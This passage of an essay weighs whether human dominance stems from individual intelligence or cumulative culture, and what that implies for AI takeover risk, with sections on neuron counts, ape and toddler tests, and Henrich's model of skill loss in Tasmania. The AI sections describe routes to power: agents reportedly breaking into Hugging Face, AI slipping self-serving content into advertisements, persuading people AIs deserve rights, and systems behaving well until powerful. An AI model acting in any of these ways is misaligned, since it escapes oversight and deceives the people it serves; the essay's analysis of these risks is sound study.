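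The niche Pinker describes depends on more than brains. It combines know-how, language and cooperation between unrelated people, and he argues that each makes the other two more valuable. For instance, language is more useful to a species that has something to teach, and people can trade know-how.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that this account still overrates individual reasoning. They describe the opposing view as the idea that humans succeed because of bigger brains and "more computing power". They agree that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that nobody is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Both sides cite Inuit equipment such as parkas, kayaks and harpoons. Pinker treats it as evidence of what people can do by reasoning about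 local conditions, while Boyd and colleagues think it is too complex for any individual to have invented. Grace's view is closer to theirs, although she says she hasn't read *The Secret of Our Success*, which she cites as the standard reference on the subject.

The cognitive niche makes the worry about AI more precise than the gorilla comparison does. If AI systems could devise new strategies in hours while laws and institutions took years to respond, people would be in something like the armadillo's position. The parallel is imperfect, because people also reason in real time and can use AI to do it faster. The humans Pinker describes also depended on one another, unlike a solitary machine that won by calculation alone.

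### What AI systems inherit

In 2016 Levy imagined that an AI system might learn human culture from journals, newspapers and novels, "all conveniently digitized for easy access". Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of this text, so a model starts with much of what Bob's society has written down, while Alice had almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that language models are good at retrieving and applying memorised information. They cite GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but say this shows very little about its ability to practise law.

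Grace's best guess, though, is that AI systems would easily do better than humans at both coordinating and drawing on shared knowledge. In that case, they may be even better placed to compete with humans than the story about individual intelligence suggests, and the conclusion would change little even if that story gets human history wrong.

The main reason to expect AIs to coordinate better than people is that they can be copied. A human expert can pass on her skill only by teaching it, which may take years, and her students may not share her goals. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can exchange text much faster than people talk. But they may also share blind spots, and copies working for different customers have different instructions.

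Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Grace on Twitter that humans can't combine into superintelligent corporations. A firm with a hundred thousand employees has a hundred thousand separate minds that communicate slowly, and possibly none of them understands the whole problem. One larger mind might therefore do things that no number of people working together could, such as solving the hardest mathematical problems, which is Grace's example. If Soares is right, the number of people who worked on the Manhattan Project is a poor measure of how much better than a person a mind would have to be.

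He also argued that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, prove that some enormous powers are limited only by thinking. His idea seems to be that physics allows machinery far beyond anything humans can design, so a mind that understood chemistry well enough could build it without first recreating industrial society. Ribosomes show that such machinery can exist, but they arose through evolutionary trial and error, so they are not evidence that anyone could design something similar by thought alone.

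These replies suggest that whichever explanation of human dominance is true, it doesn't settle whether computing power would let an AI take over. The cultural account is still useful for identifying what an AI system might lack.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People learn much by copying habits and working beside others, and benefit from knowledge built into objects. A factory's owner profits from the thinking of the engineers who built it, even if Grace is right that neither the owner nor anyone on the internet could find that thinking written down. Philosophers disagree about whether know-how, such as the ability to ride a bicycle, reduces to a set of facts. Levy thinks it does not. If so, an AI system could not acquire all of human culture by reading alone and would also need a suitable body.

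Organisations have unwritten knowledge too, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, so developers will have to learn what works in each industry and sometimes in each firm. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly they could learn on real roads. Factories were also slow to benefit from electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came after owners learned by experiment how to redesign whole factories around production lines and how to organise and train workers differently.

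If so, more compute will not always help. The *bitter lesson* of AI research is that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for research methods but say it has never been close to true for products. Social media companies use general learning models to recommend posts, but the surrounding software can run to about a million lines of code. That example is somewhat weaker now that AI agents can finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Their point about experiments on people holds up better, because a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond however much compute is available.

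Unwritten knowledge is more likely to delay AI systems than to stop them. Grace expects they could learn it as people do, if people gave them the same opportunities. Developers could also copy what one system had learned into many others, unless privacy rules or contracts prevented it, whereas each human apprentice has to start again. A system with money could instead pay people who already had the knowledge.

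### Rights, money and access

The power of an AI system that knew everything people know would still depend on its place in society. Grace thinks a moderately superhuman system would have no more reason to build up a private stock of technology than a household has today, and that it would instead sell its labour, so everyone could use the results. A person who sells her labour can save her wages and gradually become powerful. AI systems probably won't be paid, because they don't need wages as a motive to work, so the money will go to their owners. Employers also have reason to avoid even very able workers whose values they don't understand and can't check.

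The argument for danger assumes that intelligence eventually outweighs such disadvantages. In Grace's example, Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David controls more resources. For Charlotte to win in the end, her share of control has to grow despite David's head start, and Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect that.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI systems must earn access. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job. Security engineers also follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. An AI system can't remove these limits by improving its own design because, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, they are external to the system.

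Institutions do not always wait for proof of reliability, though. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic had tested with apparently good results. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. That failure involved no deception, and a system that behaved well only until it had enough power would be harder to catch, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can also help to solve. They exclude military AI from their analysis, and armed forces are among the institutions that might give AI systems the most dangerous powers.

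Institutions may not stay as cautious as they have been, either. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* agrees that safety slows the adoption of AI but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If that is right, the history of electricity and cars may be a poor guide to what institutions will do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours making society more resilient over restricting AI, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

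An AI system might also get access that nobody meant to give it, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Grace mentions less noticeable routes, such as an AI system that writes advertisements and slips in material that serves its own goals. She also imagines AI systems persuading people that AIs are an oppressed minority and deserve power. Withholding rights and money therefore does limit AI, but only while people keep withholding them and can protect what they have.

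### The comparison with corporations

Grace develops her objection about corporations by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument for AI danger. By the same steps, corporations should end up controlling humanity's future, though people rarely consider them a threat to human survival. One could answer that corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then include those conditions too.

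One such condition comes from Carlsmith's point that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, and another comes from Soares's remark about stacking. Both are plausible. An employee can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, so a board that planned to seize a country would have trouble finding staff to do it. Copies of an AI model would not provide this check unless their developers had trained them to refuse.

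Corporations also show how much an organisation can achieve without a superhuman mind. The law lets them own property, sign contracts and outlive their founders, but courts, tax authorities, competitors and other powerful groups restrain them. AI systems would face the same restraints, so the comparison is fairly reassuring as long as AI systems do a modest share of the work in firms that people run. It is much less reassuring for a company whose managers, engineers and accountants are all copies of one model, because that company would have a corporation's legal rights without the human staff who might refuse to cooperate.

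## Comparing humans with other species

The dispute over whether brains or culture made humans dominant depends partly on how much humans differ from apes before culture has shaped them. Biologists have looked for this difference by counting brain cells, and psychologists by giving children and apes the same problems.

### Counting neurons

Elephants and whales have heavier brains than people do. Correcting for body size puts humans first, but it also ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, even though the apes behave more flexibly. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. She breaks brain tissue down into loose cell nuclei, marks those that belong to neurons, and counts samples under a microscope. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, applied this method to one male African elephant. Avelino-de-Souza,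 Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, counted the cells in half of one whale's brain and doubled the result. They also note that humans have about twice as many neurons in the cerebral cortex as gorillas and orangutans. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives a ratio of about three to one for the whole brain.

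| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 0.5 kg | about 29 billion | about 8 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, where they may help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of the brain's planning and reasoning, has only a third as many neurons as ours.

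The whale figure is more contentious. Researchers who counted cells in thin slices of tissue had estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale more than 37 billion, which is over twice the human number. If they were right, the number of cortical neurons could not explain why humans are special. Herculano-Houzel's group suspects that they sampled too little tissue, but its own figure for the pilot whale, about 3 billion, is a prediction rather than a count.

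Humans have so many cortical neurons because they are large primates. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, so brain weight rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.29. In primates the exponent is 1.13. Ten times as many neurons therefore require about 20 times the brain weight in other mammals, but only about 13 times in primates. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the weight expected of a primate with 86 billion neurons. By the same rule, a primate brain a third as heavy as ours should have about 33 billion neurons, and a chimpanzee should have about that many or slightly fewer.

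These counts fit the view that humans dominate because their brains compute more. But humans also rank first in culture, which may have helped supply the energy their neurons need. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other apes, and Herculano-Houzel has proposed that they did so by cooking.

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours but died out around 40,000 years ago, so brain size alone evidently did not decide which kind of human survived. Our ancestors may still have had better brains, since skulls don't preserve neurons or their wiring, or they may have had larger and better-connected populations. Later skulls suggest that human brains have shrunk somewhat since the last ice age, although researchers disagree about how much and when. If they did shrink, brain growth can't explain the rise in human power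 since then, though earlier growth could have been necessary to start it.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better on every kind of problem. If humans are instead specialised for learning from one another, children should start out ahead only on social problems. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each completed 16 tasks over three to five hours. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

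| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Solving a problem after watching a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks, while children did about twice as well on social ones. But without the test of learning by watching, which had only three trials, the children's social lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on physical tasks is also an average of quite different results. Children did better at inferring a hidden cause, such as a reward rattling in a cup. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be distinctive in understanding unseen causes generally, including other people's thoughts.

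The children's age matters too. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of similar ages on 14 tasks. At two, the children matched the apes on physical tasks and did better on social ones. By four, they did better on both, while the apes' physical scores had stayed the same. Children may use their social skills to learn about the physical world, as the cultural account predicts, or human general intelligence may take longer to develop.

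Results from other species raise doubts about how much such tests measure. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave Herrmann's tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either brain size matters little for these abilities, or the tasks are too easy to show what a larger brain can do. If the tasks are too easy, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal.

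### Chimpanzees at memory and guessing games

The best-known case of an ape beating people involves Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Japan. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that after seeing five numerals for 210 milliseconds, he could touch their hidden positions in order with about 79% accuracy. None of nine people came close. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) pointed out in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that Ayumu had practised far more than the people had. Two people matched him after practice. According to Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students to outperform Ayumu.

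People have caught up most clearly on the five-numeral test. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a somewhat easier version online and recruited about 170 players. On five numerals, 66 players had average scores within 5% of Ayumu's. But on nine numerals, the best player succeeded only 18% of the time, while chimpanzees have reportedly managed eight numerals 80% of the time. Most players had little practice, so these results don't show what a trained person could do. Collins also cites *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, a review in which Read, Manrique and Walker estimate that chimpanzees have a working memory of about two items, less than human adults have, and question whether Ayumu's task measures working memory at all.

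Chimpanzees also do well in simple contests. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of players pressed left or right on touch screens. One player won if both chose the same side, and the other won if they chose different sides.

Suppose that matching on the left earns the matcher three times the reward of matching on the right. If the mismatcher chose each side half the time, the matcher could exploit this by always choosing left. The mismatcher should therefore choose right three quarters of the time, so that the matcher expects the same reward from either side (¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1). The players are in a *Nash equilibrium* when each player's choices are a best reply to the other's.

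In three games where the theory predicted that mismatchers would choose the right-hand option 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, chimpanzees chose it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. In the one game that both species played, chimpanzees were 2 percentage points from equilibrium on average and people were 13.5 points away. The chimpanzees had more experience with touch screens and played against their own mothers or offspring, whereas the people played strangers and could not talk. Martin and colleagues doubt that these differences explain the whole gap. They suggest that human evolution may have traded some skill at tracking rivals for language. Chimpanzees' skill at outguessing rivals has not given them control over even their own forests.

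### Children who copy too much

Apes and children also learn different things from a demonstration. In *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* (1993), two-year-olds and chimpanzees watched a person use a rake in one of two ways to reach an object. The children used the method they had seen. The chimpanzees learned that the rake was useful, but they behaved the same way whichever method they had watched.

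Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 12 young chimpanzees how to get food from a box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then got the food by using the stick in a hole in the front. Chimpanzees that started with an opaque box put the stick into the useless hole in a median of 59% of their attempts. With a transparent box, which showed that the top hole led nowhere, the median fell to 6%. Sixteen children aged three and four kept copying the useless actions even when they could see through the box. In a pilot study, children had said they thought the game was about copying, so the experimenter left the room while each child tried.

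Psychologists call this copying of needless actions *over-imitation*. Adults copy such actions more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes several other claims about human uniqueness, finds no good evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

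The chimpanzees look cleverer here, but people often need to copy steps they don't understand. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and removing them can take days of grating, soaking and drying. A cook who skipped a step that seemed pointless might make her family ill so slowly that she never found out why. Copying every step preserves the method even when nobody can explain why it works.

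Copying can also hold back improvement. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* reports that most children who tried a second way to open a puzzle box went back to the first, including 85% of those whose first method was less efficient. In an earlier experiment, only 20% of chimpanzees returned to an inefficient method after learning a better one, although they were tested in groups and may have been following the majority. Culture can accumulate only if some people depart from what they were taught and others copy the improvements.

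### What other animals can learn from each other

Two experiments published in March 2024 cast doubt on the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could not work out for themselves. Many researchers held this view until recently. They thought that an ape that seems to copy a skill is reinventing it, after noticing from others where the food is or which objects to use.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups in a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned after watching. It was still hard: a chimpanzee called Maggie watched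 289 successes and never learned.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a box of sugar solution that opened only if a bee pushed a blue tab and then a red one. Bees in three colonies without a demonstrator failed to open it during 36 to 72 hours of access. When untrained bees foraged alongside trained ones, five of 15 learned to open it. An animal with only about a million neurons can therefore learn something from others that it is very unlikely to discover alone.

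In both experiments, however, people invented the solution and taught it to the first animal. The bees learned the first step only after the researchers temporarily rewarded it. The experiments show that animals can pass on a difficult skill, but not that they would build on it. Bridges and colleagues mention pigeons whose flight routes improved as experimenters replaced members of each pair, though a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route. Chimpanzees also seem unable to learn to make stone tools from demonstrations. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* describes four chimpanzees that failed to learn to make and use sharp flakes under any of six teaching conditions.

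The claim that only human culture accumulates has therefore become harder to defend, and some researchers now make a narrower one. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that many animals accumulate some culture, but only human culture is *open-ended*, meaning improvements lead to further improvements without any obvious limit. For example, a better way of fishing for termites only helps catch termites, while a better furnace can improve tools, weapons and cooking pots, and eventually lead to engines.

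### What the gap might mean for AI

Yudkowsky compares chimpanzees with humans to argue that a small change in brains can bring a large gain in power. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, and their brains still have the same basic design. Humans have perhaps three times as many neurons, but their power is greater by a much larger factor. Evolution produced this difference without foresight, so engineers might produce a similar one with a modest improvement to an AI system. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, in which he makes this comparison.

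Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to this kind of argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees' ancestors survived by finding food, avoiding predators and competing with one another, so evolution did not select them for science, technology or accumulating culture. Small changes that would have made them much better at these skills could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once the skills began to help with survival and reproduction, selection could improve them quickly. Similarly, a company that has never tried to save fuel may find large savings in its first week of trying, unlike one that has tried for years.

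AI developers have wanted useful systems from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and make relatively steady progress. If so, the jump from apes to humans is a poor guide to AI. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that developers select for performance on the tasks they measure. A small change might greatly improve an ability they hadn't measured, just as evolution hadn't selected for technological ability.

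*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers a third possibility, that humans passed a threshold. Its author and several commenters suspect that the crucial difference was the ability to keep and build on knowledge across generations. To see how such a threshold could work, suppose each generation adds 4% to existing knowledge. If it also forgets 5%, knowledge shrinks until only what individuals can easily rediscover is left. If it forgets 3%, knowledge grows by 1% per generation and is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 generations.

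A small change in brains could produce this difference by making people slightly better at copying, so Yudkowsky could be right that a small cause had a large effect. But humans have already passed the threshold for accumulating knowledge, and it can only be passed once. One commenter concludes that AI systems cannot be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and the only remaining difference is speed. Speed could still matter enormously, though. Cutting forgetting from 3% to 2% would double the growth rate, and an AI "generation" might last days instead of decades. Another commenter suggests that the ability to copy oneself could be a second threshold.

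### Why the explanations are hard to test

These explanations make different predictions. If better brains were enough, humans without inherited culture should do far better than apes, and human power should have risen soon after the brains appeared. If Christiano is right, abilities that developers deliberately pursue should usually improve without sudden jumps. If culture crossed a threshold, human power should depend on how well people preserve and share knowledge, even when their brains stay the same.

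The long delay between modern brains and modern power, which Levy stressed, fits the threshold account fairly well, but it is not decisive. Growth of 1% per generation would look like almost nothing for a long time. People also relied on cooking and other inherited techniques long before they farmed, so there may never have been a period when they had modern brains but almost no accumulated culture.

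The most direct test would be to raise human children without any culture and compare them with apes, but that would be unethical. Children found after years of isolation don't provide the answer, because they have usually also suffered neglect and missed the normal period for learning language. Testing ordinary adults doesn't provide it either, because their scores reflect both their brains and their culture. For example, an adult asked which of two piles is larger can count them, using number words that other people invented.

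Herrmann and colleagues tested toddlers to reduce this problem, but their toddlers had already been talking for about a year. Abilities that appear later in childhood are even harder to separate from culture, because children spend those years learning from the people around them. Training can also distort the comparison in the animal's favour. Ayumu had learned numerals from people and practised for many sessions, while the adults who first lost to him were new to the task.

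## Experiments and field records on how groups build up knowledge

Expeditions have sometimes shown by accident how capable adults fare without the knowledge that local people rely on. Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain in 1845 with about 130 men to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. His two ships had steam engines and carried food for about three years. In 1846 ice trapped them near King William Island. Franklin died the next summer, and in April 1848 the 105 survivors abandoned the ships and walked south, but all of them died. Inuit had long lived in the region by hunting seals at breathing holes in the ice, building snow houses and sewing clothes from caribou skin. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and then completed the route.

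Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861, and ran out of food on the way back, at Cooper Creek. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and pound nardoo, but Wills wrote in his journal that they kept getting weaker although they ate about two kilograms a day. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha method of preparing it probably limited the damage, and the explorers seem to have copied only part of that method. Both leaders had died by early July 1861. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a search party found him in September.

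Levy cited cases like these as evidence that intelligence without culture achieves little. They show that capable adults can fail to work out in months what their neighbours know. But Franklin's men were already weak, and even expert hunters might not have been able to feed 105 people where Inuit lived in small, scattered groups. People also retell the disasters more often than the successes. Amundsen's success suggests that acquiring knowledge is much easier than creating it. Inuit techniques took many generations to develop, and he learned enough of them in two winters because people there taught him.

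### Copying the most skilled person

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation of how groups develop such techniques, and how they lose them, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). His model follows the average skill of a group at one craft, such as making nets:

1. The group has *N* learners, and some are better at the craft than others.
2. Everyone in the next generation picks out the most skilled person and tries to copy what that person does.
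3. Most copies are worse than the original. The most common result is worse by an amount α.
4. Results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment.
5. The following generation copies whoever is now the best.

In each generation, average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula combines a gain and a loss. The best of *N* people is better than the average person by β × ln *N*, which is what learners would gain if they copied perfectly. They actually fall short of the expert by α − 0.577β on average. Subtracting this loss from the gain gives the formula.

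The number 0.577 comes from Henrich's assumption that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The average of this curve is 0.577β above its most common value, so α, the distance from the expert to the most common copy, is larger than the average loss. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 1.28β rather than β.

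Average skill grows only if the number of learners is above a threshold:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A craft is harder to sustain if copies usually fall far short of the original (large α) or rarely differ from one another (small β). The table shows how quickly the threshold rises with α/β.

| α/β | Learners needed | Chance that a given learner surpasses the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 1 in 55 |
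| 6 | 227 | 1 in 400 |
| 8 | 1,670 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 1 in 22,000 |

At the threshold, somebody surpasses the old expert in about 43% of generations, and those gains just offset the losses in the other generations. A smaller group waits longer for each improvement and loses more in between.

Suppose a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000. A craft with a ratio of 8, which had been improving by 0.87β per generation, now declines by 0.51β. A simpler craft with a ratio of 4 keeps improving, but more slowly. In the model, an isolated group can therefore lose its most complex techniques while its simple ones get better.

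Many people learn crafts from their parents rather than from an expert. Henrich finds that this slows changes in skill but does not move the threshold. If learners copy the best person only a fifth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill rises or falls a fifth as fast.

### Better learners or more learners

Both explanations of human dominance fit this formula, since better brains would reduce α and larger or better-connected societies would increase *N*. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* quotes Henrich's summary of his own view, "it's better to be social than smart". But in his formula, adding learners is a rather weak substitute for ability, because the gain depends on the logarithm of *N*. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β per generation, whether the group grows from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. For a craft with an α/β ratio of 8, reducing α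 by a tenth adds 0.8β, and halving it lowers the number of learners needed from 1,670 to 31.

Population size could still explain most of recent history, because human populations have grown enormously while brains have hardly changed. A thousandfold increase in learners adds 6.9β, nearly enough to offset an α of 8β. The model therefore fits the view that culture explains the difference between modern and Stone Age people, and fits equally well the view that better brains explain the difference between people and chimpanzees.

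If α is below 0.577β, the threshold is less than one, so a lone learner can keep improving a craft. Henrich accepts that individual reasoning can achieve this for simple skills, but he thinks it rarely does so for long, because a few generations use up the improvements that ordinary experience and deduction can find. His argument assumes human powers of deduction. A mind that reasoned much better might find many more improvements before it got stuck, and would then need a large group less.

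Variety among learners also helps. Learners who all make the same mistakes have a small β and give the next generation little to choose from. This could be a weakness for a society of identical AI copies.

In the formula, skill rises without limit above the threshold because α stays the same however good the expert becomes. Real apprentices have more to learn as a craft advances, but no more years to learn it in. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) modelled this growing burden on learners and found that culture then reaches a maximum complexity. The maximum was lowest when learners copied people at random and higher when they copied whoever was most successful overall. It was highest when they chose the best version of each skill separately, since copying everything a successful person does includes copying their bad habits. If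 learning time limits human culture, a faster or longer-lived learner could take it further, even without a larger group.

### Group size in the laboratory

In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested the effect of group size by putting 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video of how to draw a fairly simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, then played 15 rounds of a computer game, choosing one of the two to draw each time. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch, and after every round the players saw their teammates' designs and scores. According to Science News Explores, most players began with tools worse than those in the video, but groups of 8 or 16 ended with tools as good as the video's or better, with little difference between the two sizes.

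Larger groups were also less likely to give up the net. The third column of this table shows the share of groups that would have given it up if each player had independently had an 80% chance of drawing an arrowhead in the last round.

| Group size | Groups with only arrowheads at the end | Expected with independent players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
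| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

The two columns are close, so chance alone could explain why larger groups kept the net. A school of 500 is more likely than a school of 20 to have a pupil who plays the harp, even if its pupils are no more musical. Andersson and Read reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

Derex and colleagues (2014) objected in *Derex et al. reply* that this analysis treated players as independent despite its claim that the group affected them. They found that players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw the net, but the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.11). They also argued that group size should matter mainly through the harp effect. That is a fair reply, since the same effect drives Henrich's model. But the experiment is better evidence that large groups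 preserve complex skills than that they make each member more skilled.

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that varied the number of people each learner could learn from. In the first, chains of ten "generations" of newcomers learned to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Skill improved steadily over the generations when learners could see the work of five predecessors, but did not improve when they could see the work of only one. In the second, the chains began with people who had been taught to tie a set of complicated knots. Skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster with one predecessor than with five. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five predecessors did better than everyone with one.

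The opposite happened with paper planes. Fay and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, let each participant learn from one, two or four earlier planes. The planes flew further over the generations only when participants saw a single plane, and even then they improved only about as much as those of people who practised alone. Participants who saw more planes had better ones to choose from but did not make good use of them. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra designs overloaded their working memory.

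The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Anyone can throw a paper plane, see how far it goes and fold another, so other people's examples help less than they do with unfamiliar software or a complicated knot. Henrich's model also assumes that learners can recognise the best example and attend to it without effort, which may not be true when they have four planes to study and little time. A learner with a much larger working memory might gain more from a crowd than people do.

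### Improving a wheel without understanding it

If technology improves mainly because people keep what works, understanding the world better may bring less power than it seems to. In 2019 Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this with a wheel that rolled down a metre-long track. Participants could slide a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub let the wheel speed up more easily, and an uneven arrangement could give it an extra push at the start. The fastest wheels combined both effects.

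Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the last two arrangements the previous person had tried, with their speeds. The wheels became considerably faster along the chain. The researchers also showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would roll faster. The last people in each chain did no better on this test than the first, although their own wheels were much better.

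In other chains, participants also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked for the next person. The theories did not make the wheels any faster. Most covered only one of the two effects, and participants who received such a theory tended to explore that effect and neglect the other.

In a partial replication published in 2021, François Osiurak and his colleagues found that understanding did improve as the wheels got faster. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects work, still plays an important part in improving technology. Participants in the original experiment could also compare two arrangements, guess which change had helped and try more of it, even if they couldn't explain the physics, so they were not moving the weights at random.

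The wheel is also unusually easy to improve by trial and error. It has four adjustable parts, and each trial gives an exact speed within seconds. A boat has many more parts, and the flaws in a bad design may appear only in a storm. When trials are slow or dangerous, reasoning that rules out bad designs in advance should be much more useful. The experiment shows that people can improve a technology without fully understanding it, but it provides little evidence on how much faster a mind that did understand it would make improvements.

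### What Tasmania lost

Henrich built his model to explain the unusually simple tools of the Aboriginal people of Tasmania. Their ancestors walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas turned Tasmania into an island. By Henrich's account, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

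Some of the missing tools had once existed on the island. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in deposits from 7,000 years ago. The ratio was 15 to one by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared within about 500 years. Tasmanians probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which may have been lost for the same reason. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period. The model predicts this combination, in which complex skills decline while simpler ones improve.

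Starting from a population of 4,000, Henrich excluded children and one sex to estimate that Tasmania had 1,000 learners for a typical craft, or 800 if older people were also excluded. In his model, a craft with 1,000 learners declines if α/β is above about 7.5. But he had no measurements of α or β for a bone point or a fishing net, and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them. Without those measurements, the model can fit almost any pattern in which the harder crafts disappear.

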